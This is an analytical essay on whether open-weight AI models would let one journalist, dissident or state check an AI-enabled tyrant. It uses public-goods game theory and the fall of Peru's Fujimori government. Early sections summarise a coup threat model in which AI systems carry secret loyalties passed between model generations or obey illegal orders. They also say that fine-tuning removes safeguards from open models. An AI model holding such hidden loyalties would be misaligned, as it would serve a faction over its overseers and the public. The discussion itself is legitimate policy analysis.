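# Whether a single capable defender is enough to check AI-enabled tyranny

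## The claim that one person can do harm but protection takes many

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it in private and retrain it without asking the developer. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its owner's servers, and users reach it through a website or an app. One argument for publishing the weights of powerful models is that if the public has capable AI, a government or company that tries to use AI to rule without accountability will face opponents who have it too. An objection is that one malicious person with such a model might do enormous damage alone, while stopping a tyrant takes a great many people acting together.

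### Why nobody can recall open weights

When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch it, close a user's account or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how these options disappear once the weights are released. Nobody can monitor use centrally, users can switch off any filter outside the model, and modified copies pass from one group to another across borders. Refusals trained into the model are fragile too. People have already retrained thousands of open text models on small sets of new examples, a process called fine-tuning, to disable their safeguards.

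Open models are also not far behind closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead of the best closed models at less than a year, and *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts it at about six months. If that gap holds, whatever a closed model can do today, good or bad, will fairly soon be widely and permanently available.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

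AI-enabled tyranny is rule without effective accountability, by people who use AI surveillance, propaganda, force or administration to seize or keep power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how it could begin. It starts from the observation that "even dictators rely on others". Soldiers have to carry out orders, officials have to process them and workers have to keep the economy running, and any of them might refuse. AI that outperforms human experts could remove the need for these people, and the paper describes three ways a small group could exploit this.

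The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, which can be built without secrecy. Suppose a military replaces soldiers with robots during a tense standoff with a rival, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the leader, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

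The second route is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. In the worrying case, a chief executive whose company has handed its research over to AI systems tells those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation then builds it into the next, until a military buys systems that pass every security test but still serve someone outside the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that slipping such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, but they expected automated research to make it much easier.

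The third route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design and political strategy for themselves. The authors argue that if everyone had those capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could hold it back.

Open weights help most directly against exclusive access, since a published model gives outsiders some of what the insiders have. But outsiders get it late, and Forethought warns that once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of months could become an enormous gap. Open weights help less directly against the other two routes, because a capable model on a dissident's laptop does not change whom an army's robots obey.

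### The objection, step by step

Publishing a model's weights moves it from one accountable owner to perhaps millions of people, a few of whom will want to cause mass death or destruction. If the model is capable enough, one of them can succeed without help. But a tyrant gives way only when many people act together, by refusing orders, striking or protesting in the streets, and giving people the model does not make them act together. Wide release is therefore certain to create a danger, while the protection it offers against tyranny is doubtful.

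The idea that one person can do enormous harm goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that devastation becomes extremely likely, because some people would use it even if it also harmed them. The more destructive the technology, the less easy it has to be to use to pose this danger. Civilisation might cope if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but probably not if the same team could release a germ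 that kills billions.

The risk of catastrophe rises quickly with the number of holders. Suppose each of *N* holders independently has a small probability *p* of attempting a catastrophe and succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, the risk is 0.1% with a thousand holders, 63% with a million, and practically certain with ten million. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million has the motive, but *p* also depends on competence, and how much competence is needed depends on the model. He guesses that halving the number of malicious people would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because for many possible technologies the remaining half would be more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

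Writers on internet forums have applied the argument to AI. *What am I missing re open source LLMs* raises the worry, without finding an answer to it, that one sophisticated open model could wipe out everyone, which would be worse than anything a greedy few might do with a closed one. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, by Felix, considers weapons that are far cheaper to use than to defend against. For example, an attacker could release two pandemics at once, at little extra cost, against a defender who had prepared for one. Felix concludes that a central authority has to control such technology before it spreads, and that the resulting concentration of power would "probably" be tolerable, since even a slightly altruistic elite could afford to keep everybody comfortable.

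The danger is not certain. Bostrom treats the existence of a black ball as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is none. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, had not seen any data series showing small groups becoming more destructive over time. *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterror attacks by non-state groups is zero. It predicts that AI will make such attacks slightly worse before it makes them vastly worse, which would give governments time to react, but concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that this warning might never come. The danger grows with the number of holders if a model is capable enough, which has to be tested for each model.

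To stabilise a world with a Type-1 vulnerability, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the feed for suspicious acts. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom concedes that better tools of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. Using such a system to stop one person from doing harm would therefore make it matter much more whether protection against tyranny takes many people.

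### Where the second half comes from

The second half of the claim, that a tyrant yields only to many people acting together, is harder to attribute. Bostrom, the forum writers, and Davidson and colleagues do not state it outright. It is a reconstruction from passing remarks by them and others, though the older literature on mass resistance may well contain a direct statement.

The claim rests mainly on the remark about dictators. If rulers depend on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, the natural way to stop them is for many of those people to stop cooperating. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* makes a similar point about large undertakings in general. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and whoever runs such a project has to persuade the workforce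 that it is at least acceptable. A commenter who replied to Felix adds that ordinary people won political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, because rulers then had to fear them in numbers. Contrary to the objection, the commenter concludes that cheap offensive weapons in many hands are a good thing.

Together, these points make a reasonable premise about past tyrants, but it is less clear that the premise holds for tyrants who use AI. Davidson and colleagues mention tyrants' dependence on others because they expect AI to end it. Once machines do the work and the policing, they write, strikes and civil disobedience might stop working. Mass action would then not be a dependable alternative to the lone defender, and if the lone defender also fails, there may be no check left. Before automation has gone that far, both kinds of resistance could still matter.

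If a single capable defender is enough, the formula for misuse also describes protection, with *p* as the chance that a given holder is willing and able to defend. If millions of people hold the model, at least one will probably do so. But the formula doesn't apply if protection needs a hundred thousand people to act on the same day. Much therefore depends on whether protection against tyranny is what economists call a best-shot good, a shared benefit whose level is set by the largest single contribution.

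### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

The public debate about open weights has mostly been about issues other than this claim. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. OpenAI and Google later did. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), eventually listed roughly 270 signatories, but not Anthropic.

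The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, create competition, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They grant that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but respond that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a closed company would miss. They hardly discuss tyranny. They come closest when they warn about leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", but that warning is more about suppliers than rulers.

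Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But weights cannot be withdrawn after release, and he doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology it might favour attackers, since an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to roll out. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

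Amodei's first concern is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or for deep repression at home. Amodei considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes its weights, because the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the army and the security ministry. That seems right, but it concerns only the tyrant's model and leaves open whether a different model would help the tyrant's opponents.

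### Four possible defenders

Others make the political case for open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for them, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited in *Media Monitor* (2026). Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, gives the most concrete version in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026). Gladstein imagines a dissident alone at a laptop, planning the next day's protest. If she used a closed model, its owner could read her questions, a government could demand them, or a spy could steal them. With a model on her own machine, she finishes the plan and gets the word out before dawn, and the government has to respond.

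The privacy argument is good, and so is Gladstein's point that closed models generally require a credit card, which billions of people lack. Gladstein admits, though, that the models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need. But in this story a crowd turns up in the morning. The model has replaced the dissident's staff but not the protesters, so the example fits the objection about as well as it fits the case for open weights.

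A fair test needs defenders who might plausibly succeed without the help of many others. The four candidates are a journalist, a dissident network, an opposition region and a rival state. A journalist may have only documents and an audience, whereas a region can hold territory and a state can train its own AI models. A region or state contains many people, so it counts as a single defender only to the extent that it decides and acts as one.

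Exposing an abuse means obtaining proof of it and making that proof public. Resisting an abuse means stopping it or making it harder or riskier to carry out, by legal, technical, political or military means. Checking a ruler requires more, because the exposure or resistance has to make the ruler change course or lose power. A government may carry on after a journalist has fully exposed its crime, and a network of hackers can hurt a regime for months without changing what it does.

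The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests judging the danger of an open model by its marginal risk, the risk its release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. An open model's benefit to defenders should be judged the same way, by what it would have added to the means each defender already had. The other question in each case is whether one defender's action was enough to make a ruler yield or worked only because many others acted too.

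## What it means for one defender to be enough

Protection from a tyrant is a public good, which means it benefits everybody in a group, including people who did nothing to provide it. If a newspaper brings down a corrupt minister, people who never bought the paper benefit too. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that contributions often combine in other ways, and that the way they combine affects how many people leave the work to others.

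### Four ways to combine contributions

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses city walls to explain three of these rules. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the efforts of *n* people and *X* the protection they all get.

- Total effort: *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ. The city has one wall, and its strength depends on all the builders' work put together.
- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The wall is higher in some places than others, and attackers come over at the lowest point.
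- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.
- Threshold: *X* = 1 if at least *k* of the *n* people contribute, and *X* = 0 otherwise. Varian has no wall for this one, but a gate that takes ten people to shut would do.

If each of *n* people either contributes or doesn't, and defense succeeds when at least *k* of them contribute, then *k* = 1 is a best shot and *k* = *n* is a weakest link. The claim that one defender is enough means that *k* = 1.

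Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a low-lying island called Anarchia, an example Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along one stretch of the shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so nobody gains by building higher than the lowest of their neighbours' dykes. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, because nobody can leave the work to someone else when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. The best-shot rule, by contrast, fits a community that needs one overwhelmingly important thing, which any member's effort might secure.

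Real cases are often mixtures. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985) ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary sum, and if only the smallest contribution has any weight, it is the weakest link. Exposure might instead give full weight to the largest contribution and a little to the next, because a second journalist who confirms a story adds something, though less than the first did. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley 2007) studies a related formula that approaches the best-shot rule as one parameter changes. Once the formula is close enough to a best shot, its equilibria, the situations in which nobody could do better by changing only their own contribution, are exactly those of a pure best shot. So the theory can be useful even if exposure doesn't fit the rule perfectly.

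### Who has to be lucky every time

Safety from misuse is a weakest-link good. Suppose *h*ᵢ is the harm that holder *i* of a dangerous model does, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (catastrophe), and that everyone suffers from the worst of it. Then harm is max(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ), and safety is

1 − max(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ) = min(1 − *h*₁, …, 1 − *h*ₙ).

Calling safety a weakest-link good is therefore the same as calling harm a best-shot good among attackers. After its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA told the British government that the IRA would "only have to be lucky once", while the government had to be lucky every time. Kovenock and Roberson use the remark to illustrate weakest-link defence.

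Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyse a defender who must win on every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. If there are many fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero, even with an advantage on each, and the defender sometimes gives up without a fight.

Brooks points out, though, that an islander on Anarchia doesn't have to rely on her neighbours, because she can build a dyke all the way round her own land, including the side that faces inland. This costs more, but she stays dry whatever the others do. Something similar may be true of AI misuse. A country with its own stocks of vaccines and masks might get through an epidemic that began with somebody else's carelessness. Safety from misuse is a weakest-link good only to the extent that people can't protect themselves separately, which probably varies a lot between threats such as a computer virus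 and an engineered germ.

Secrecy is also a weakest-link good, but here the ruler is the one who has to succeed every time. Chowdhury and colleagues (2016) give the example of firms that fix prices in several countries. Any one country's competition authority can uncover the plot, so detection is a best-shot good for the authorities, and the firms have to keep the secret everywhere. An autocrat who bribes the press has the same problem, since a single channel that refuses the money can broadcast what all the others suppress.

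So the theory does not support a general rule that harm takes one person and protection takes many. Causing a catastrophe and exposing a crime can both be best shots, and publishing a model's weights increases the number of people who might do either. Varian shows that if people differ in how willing they are to make an effort, a larger group will tend to include both someone more willing and someone less willing than anyone in a smaller group. Total-effort and best-shot systems therefore become more reliable as the group grows, because they depend on the most willing person, while weakest-link systems become less reliable because they depend on the least willing.

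### An example with fifty defenders

Suppose fifty journalists, activists and officials each have an independent 5% chance of obtaining and publishing proof of an abuse. The numbers in this example are invented, only to show how much the rule matters. The chance that at least one person succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, by the same formula as for misuse.

If at least *k* of them have to succeed, the chance is the sum of C(50, *j*) × 0.05^*j* × 0.95^(50−*j*) for every *j* from *k* to 50, where C(50, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of fifty. The last column of the table shows the same calculation if an open model doubles everyone's chance to 10%.

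| How many must succeed | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 72% | 97% |
| 3 | 46% | 89% |
| 5 | 10% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |

The chance drops very quickly as the number of successes required rises. A group that will almost certainly produce one success has about one chance in 6,300 of producing ten. The open model makes little difference in the first row, because with fifty people trying, somebody would almost certainly succeed without it. It makes far more difference with only five defenders, where doubling each one's chance raises the chance of at least one success from 23% to 41%. So if an open model helps lone defenders, it probably helps most in countries where very few people are left to try.

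But exposure usually isn't enough on its own, because courts, voters, soldiers or crowds have to respond to it. Suppose the chance of a sufficient response, once the proof is out, is 20%. The whole check then works about 18% of the time (0.92 × 0.20). Doubling every investigator's chance of success raises this only to 20%, whereas doubling the chance of a response raises it to 37%. The response is also often a threshold good, with a *k* in the thousands or more. In 2024, for instance, Venezuela's opposition published proof of election fraud, but the government stayed in power.

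The objection from the previous section is therefore stronger than it seems from the 92% figure, because one person may be enough for the first step but far from enough for the second. A defender who resists directly, by disabling the ruler's computers or holding territory against the army, may not need the second step, but the first is then usually much harder than publishing a document.

### Waiting for someone else

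The example treats each defender's 5% as fixed, but people may not act if they expect somebody else to, which economists call free riding. The temptation is especially strong under the best-shot rule, because only the largest contribution counts and the rest are wasted.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in two-player laboratory games under the total-effort, weakest-link and best-shot rules. Players either contributed in turn, so that the second could respond to the first, or made sealed bids at the same time. When they took turns, the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The rules differ because the first player in a best-shot game can contribute nothing and leave the second to choose between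 doing all the work and getting nothing, while a first player who tries this in a weakest-link game gets nothing. With sealed bids, the players got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

Results from pairs of people in a laboratory may not carry over to a country's journalists, because group size matters. Gillet and Van Vugt report that the weakest-link rule kept producing good results in games with two or three players, but that trouble began with more than three. Cornes and Hartley explain that under this rule every equal level of effort is an equilibrium, from zero up to the level that the least enthusiastic player wants, so if everybody else does nothing, it makes sense to do nothing too. Mass action against a ruler can stall in the same way, so a plan that needs everyone is not a safe substitute for one that needs a single volunteer.

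In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the volunteer's problems as a simple game called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* people can perform a task at a personal loss of *c*. If at least one does, everybody gets a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*; otherwise, nobody gets anything. They all decide at the same time, without talking.

Suppose that everyone waits with the same probability *q*. In equilibrium, acting and waiting have to be equally attractive, or everybody would switch to the better one. Acting yields *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting yields *b*, unless all the other *n* − 1 people wait too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). So *b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* people wait is then

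*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If the cost of acting is half the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 25% in a group of two, 42% in a group of five and 49% in a group of fifty, where each person acts with a probability of only 1.4%. A person who knows that only she can act always does, because the benefit to her exceeds the cost. In this model, a country is better off with one capable defender who knows she is alone than with fifty who each hope that someone else will act.

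That is probably too gloomy. In experiments, people volunteer less often in large groups than in small ones, but more often than the formula predicts, and it isn't clear that large groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the dilemma, notes that large groups that have overcome free riding are not hard to find. The game also leaves out any reward for being the one who acts. A reporter who breaks a big story gains a reputation that her competitors don't, so newspapers often compete to do the job that each of Diekmann's players would rather leave to someone else.

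Even when somebody steps forward, she may do too little. In Varian's model, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work under both the total-effort and the best-shot rules. She stops when further effort is no longer worth it to her, and ignores what it would be worth to everyone else. If people are all alike, she makes no more effort in a group of a million than in a group of ten.

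Open models could help by making it easier to act. In a large group, the chance that nobody acts is close to *c*/*b*, the burden of acting divided by the benefit. If a model cut the burden from half the benefit to a quarter, the chance that none of the fifty acts would fall from 49% to 24%. A cut that large is plausible when the burden is mostly months spent sifting through documents, but a model can do much less when it is mostly the risk of prison.

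### When the ruler fights back

The 92% figure also assumes that one defender's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. A ruler can break this assumption by shutting down the internet or arresting everyone on a list. If there is a 50% chance that the ruler stops all fifty defenders at once, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 92% to 46%, and adding more defenders can never raise it above 50%. If all fifty always succeed or fail together, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single defender.

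If all the defenders use the same open model, a flaw or secret loyalty in it could mislead them all in the same way. Protection depends on how many defenders the ruler would have to stop separately. An exile with a copy of the documents may add more protection than another dozen people in the capital whom the same police force can reach.

Varian also considers a defender whom someone is trying to make fail. Let *c* be the defender's cost per unit of effort and *v* the value of success to her, and let *d* be the ruler's cost per unit of effort and *w* the value to the ruler of her failure. Success depends on her effort minus the ruler's. If *c*/*v* is smaller than *d*/*w*, the ruler gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter the ruler from trying again. If it is larger, she has to make her maximum effort, and the ruler makes enough effort to keep her at that maximum. The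 side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. Varian works this out in a few lines, for one attacker and one defender, so it is only a rough guide.

Still, it suggests why lone defenders so often lose. A ruler who expects to die in prison after losing power has an enormous *w*, and taxpayers cover much of *d*. A journalist with a family has a high *c*, and most of the benefit of her success goes to other people. A rival state may have a ratio much closer to the ruler's. Having more defenders can help the weaker side, because a ruler who has to fight fifty separate contests must spend resources on each, but it doesn't help if a single blackout decides all fifty.

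AI will probably lower costs on both sides. If it halves both *c* and *d*, the winner stays the same. An open model can change the winner only if it cuts the defender's costs by a larger factor than the ruler's own AI cuts the ruler's.

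## The one television channel Peru's government did not bribe

In the 1990s Peru had regular elections, an opposition, courts, and privately owned newspapers and television. But Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the national intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, secretly paid many of the people who were supposed to restrain the government. Fujimori had won the presidency in 1990, closed Congress in 1992 and won a third term in May 2000, in an election many people regarded as rigged. Less than four months later his government collapsed, after a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman. AI played no part, but few cases look more like one defender bringing down a ruler.

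### What Montesinos paid

Montesinos made people sign receipts for their bribes, and he filmed many of the meetings so that nobody could turn on him without ruining themselves. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to estimate how much he paid in bribes to undermine each check on the government between 1998 and 2000.

| Who took the money | Typical bribe per month | Total per month |
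|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 |
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | less than $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | more than $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because the amounts are missing for 26 of them. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, got $1.5 million a month, about five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined. Channel 2 got $500,000 under a written contract that let Montesinos review every news programme before it aired and banned interviews with candidates unless he approved them in writing. The tabloid El Tío charged by the piece, asking $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

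McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, since Montesinos paid the most to remove it. The bribes were probably large partly because station owners were rich, and a few thousand dollars would not have interested them. But the channels were also deep in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe.

### Some politicians, but every large channel

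The better explanation is how many people Montesinos needed in each place. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties, two more than he needed, so none of them could hold out for a higher price. He paid another five to stay where they were and inform on their colleagues. In all, he bribed 17 of the 69 opposition members and could ignore the rest. The Supreme Court decided cases by majority vote, so he needed only three of its five judges. In the lower courts, he had some power to steer sensitive cases to friendly judges.

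A single television channel could broadcast what the others were paid to suppress, so Montesinos had to bribe every channel with a large audience, and each could demand a high price. In Congress, by contrast, at least 60 of the 69 opposition members had to refuse bribes to deny Fujimori his majority.

The newspapers El Comercio and La República and the magazine Caretas, which Montesinos did not bribe, went on criticising the government despite libel suits and death threats. On one tape he scoffs at El Comercio's print run of 80,000 and says he is worried instead about Channel 4, which reaches two million people. El Comercio also owned Channel N, a cable news channel whose monthly fee most Peruvians couldn't afford. Its audience was in the tens of thousands. Montesinos may have thought it too small to matter, or he may have known that he couldn't buy it, because one family had controlled El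 Comercio since 1898 and seems to have valued its reputation very highly.

### The Kouri tape

On 14 September 2000 Fernando Olivera, an opposition congressman, called a press conference in a Lima hotel and played a tape. It showed Montesinos paying another opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, reminding them that they would fall with him, and told Fujimori to be patient because the press was under control.

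Channel N showed the video over and over. Fujimori panicked and threatened to dismiss Montesinos, who replied that he could "set the prairie on fire", presumably by releasing the rest of his tapes. Then the other channels started to broadcast the video too, despite Montesinos's threats. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan from the chief of the secret police. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Montesinos had plastic surgery and hid in Venezuela, where the authorities arrested him and sent him back to Peru. More than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges for their part in his network.

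### A model of buying silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, give a model of when a ruler can afford to buy the whole press. A ruler who is up for re-election is either good or bad. If the ruler is bad, there is some chance that all the news outlets obtain proof of it. The ruler sees that they have it and offers each of them a bribe in private. Each outlet accepts and keeps quiet, or refuses and publishes. The voters then remove the ruler if they have seen the proof and otherwise don't. The result depends on four quantities:

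- *n* is the number of outlets.
- *a* is what the story is worth to an outlet that runs it alone. If *m* outlets run it, they share the audience and each earns *a*/*m*.
- *r* is what staying in office is worth to the ruler.
- *τ* is the transaction cost, meaning what the ruler has to spend to give an outlet a benefit worth 1. It is high where laws and courts make pay-offs difficult.

Suppose the ruler has bought every outlet but one. The last outlet could run the story alone and earn *a*, so it will accept nothing less, and a bribe worth *a* costs the ruler *τa*. One report is enough to inform the voters, so buying only some of the press is a waste of money. An outlet that gets an offer can therefore infer that the ruler is trying to buy all the others too, which puts every outlet in the same position as the last one. Silencing them all costs *nτa*. The ruler pays if this is less than *r*,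 so the press is captured if *n* < *r*/(*τa*) and free if *n* > *r*/(*τa*). If *n* = *r*/(*τa*), the ruler is indifferent and may or may not buy the press.

If *r* = 100, *a* = 10 and *τ* = 1, each outlet costs 10 to silence and the limit is ten outlets. The ruler would pay 90 to silence all the outlets if there were nine, but wouldn't try if there were eleven, because that would cost 110. If *τ* rises to 2, perhaps because prosecutors start to look into government advertising, each outlet costs 20 and the limit falls to five.

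The bribes are so large because each outlet can threaten to be the only one to run the story. If ten outlets all ran it, each would earn 1, but the ruler has to pay each of them 10. Montesinos was in much the same position, although he could afford the bribes. According to his bookkeeper, the intelligence service was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000, and a little over $3 million of that went to television.

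Two assumptions make one outlet sufficient in the model. The first is that nobody can fabricate news, so voters believe whatever proof they see. Kouri at least had to admit that he was the man in the video, whereas today he could have called it an AI fake. The second is that one report informs every voter. The model also assumes that voters who know the truth can remove the ruler, which they cannot do if the ruler counts the votes.

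The second assumption clearly didn't hold for Channel N. In the model, the ruler buys either every outlet or none, so there is never a lone honest one. Montesinos bought all but a few, which makes sense if he expected a report on Channel N to reach only its own subscribers. *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, an essay by Prat for the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates how much reach can matter with a hypothetical country of 20 million people and six news sources, where half the population gets all its news from one television channel. If the other five sources all ran a story and that channel didn't, 10 million people would never see it.

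### When one newsroom has the proof

Besley and Prat also work out a version in which outlets choose how much to spend on investigation. Many newsrooms then find proof of a scandal that is easy to uncover, but only the best do when it is hard. The ruler has to bribe only the outlets that have found proof and, with the numbers above, is willing to bribe up to ten. The story therefore comes out only if at least eleven outlets have proof, and the newsrooms that investigate most end up taking the bribes.

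Bribery turns exposure from a best-shot good, which a lone defender can provide, into a threshold good, which requires at least 11 newsrooms to succeed (*k* = 11). If each of fifty newsrooms has a 5% chance of success, bribery cuts the chance of exposure from 92% to about 0.003%.

A defender who can't be bought avoids this problem, and so does one who gives the proof away. If only one newsroom has a document, the ruler can buy its silence for 10. If that newsroom first sends copies to ten rivals, the ruler has to pay 110 to silence them all, which is more than the office is worth. Olivera did something similar when he played the tape to a room full of reporters instead of offering it to a single channel. Montesinos then had to silence all of them, including the outlets he had no contract with.

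### How many people it took

Somebody other than Channel N got the tape out of Montesinos's office, and McMillan and Zoido write that nobody knows how. In 2004 Montesinos complained at his trial that somebody had paid a public official $100,000 for it, according to a press notice from Peru's Congress, *Es paradójico que Montesinos se manifieste sobre obtención de vídeos* (2004). Olivera also had to be willing to play the tape, and as a congressman he could get reporters to come.

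Other journalists had been damaging Montesinos for years. The most important of them worked at Channel 2, the second-largest channel, whose majority owner was Baruch Ivcher, a naturalised Peruvian. In April 1997 its investigative programme, Contrapunto, reported that intelligence agents had been torturing a fellow agent, and that Montesinos's income was far above his government salary. In testimony published by CEJIL, a human-rights law organisation, a witness in the later court case said that almost half of the televisions switched on were tuned to the programme.

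The government responded with a decree under which naturalised citizens could lose their nationality, and in July 1997 it took away that of Ivcher, the channel's owner. The law did not allow foreigners to own a television channel, so a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later told a reporter that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier.

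The takeover of the channel led to noisy demonstrations in Lima, a protest from the country's bishops and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives. After the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held a hearing on the case, Fujimori withdrew Peru from the court's jurisdiction. But he stayed in power for three years after the takeover, and the government didn't restore Ivcher's nationality until November 2000, after the Kouri tape. Contrapunto did not check the government, even though it had a far larger audience than Channel N and exposed worse crimes.

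But its journalists kept going. Luis Iberico, the director of Contrapunto, told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that he had resigned on the day in September 1997 when judges and police came to take over the channel. Montesinos later paid Channel 9 $50,000 to fire Iberico and another reporter, Cecilia Valenzuela. Iberico entered Congress in July 2000 and by 2004 represented Olivera's party there. In the weeks before the tape came out, Valenzuela ran a small internet news agency that was investigating links between the intelligence service and arms traffickers. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' survey *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001), vehicles with tinted windows followed her and her telephones kept going dead. The government that fell in September 2000 had been under attack from several directions.

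### Why the other channels mattered

McMillan and Zoido think that the final check on a government is its citizens, who are "effective in concert, not alone", and that a television channel can't check a government by itself. Someone who marches against the government alone will probably go to prison, but she may help to bring it down if a hundred thousand others march with her. Each person will therefore act only if she expects many others to act, and she can't expect that if she thinks they don't know what the government has done.

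Mass protest requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If everyone in Lima has privately heard that Montesinos buys congressmen, but each person thinks the neighbours haven't, nobody will march. A national broadcast comes close to creating common knowledge, because anyone who watches can assume that the neighbours are watching too. Peruvians had long suspected that their government was crooked. The broadcasts gave them proof and let each of them see that the others had it.

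A cable channel with tens of thousands of subscribers can't do this for a country of 28 million, and there is direct evidence that Channel N couldn't. Before the 2000 election, Channel N showed a press conference by Alberto Andrade, an opposition candidate for president. On one of the tapes, Montesinos remarks that no channel had shown it and that it "never existed". He treated an event shown only on Channel N as if it hadn't happened, and nothing that followed the press conference proved him wrong.

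The Kouri tape was harder to suppress because it showed the crime itself, and the large channels picked it up. McMillan and Zoido can only guess why, but they suspect that too many people had seen or heard about the tape for the channels to keep ignoring it. Crowds were reacting too, and AP's *Secret video thrusts Peru spy chief into political scandal*, a report from the day after the press conference, describes a growing storm of protests. Channel N was probably enough to expose the bribe, but checking the government also took the other channels, the public, and two rulers who turned on each other as soon as they were frightened.

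### What one channel did to an election in Russia

Peru is a single case, and nobody can observe what would have happened in September 2000 without Channel N. Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999 comes closer to an experiment. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and it campaigned openly against Unity, the party that backed Vladimir Putin. About three quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares the election results in places with and without the signal. It argues that, after allowing for measurable differences between places, NTV's availability was more or less accidental.

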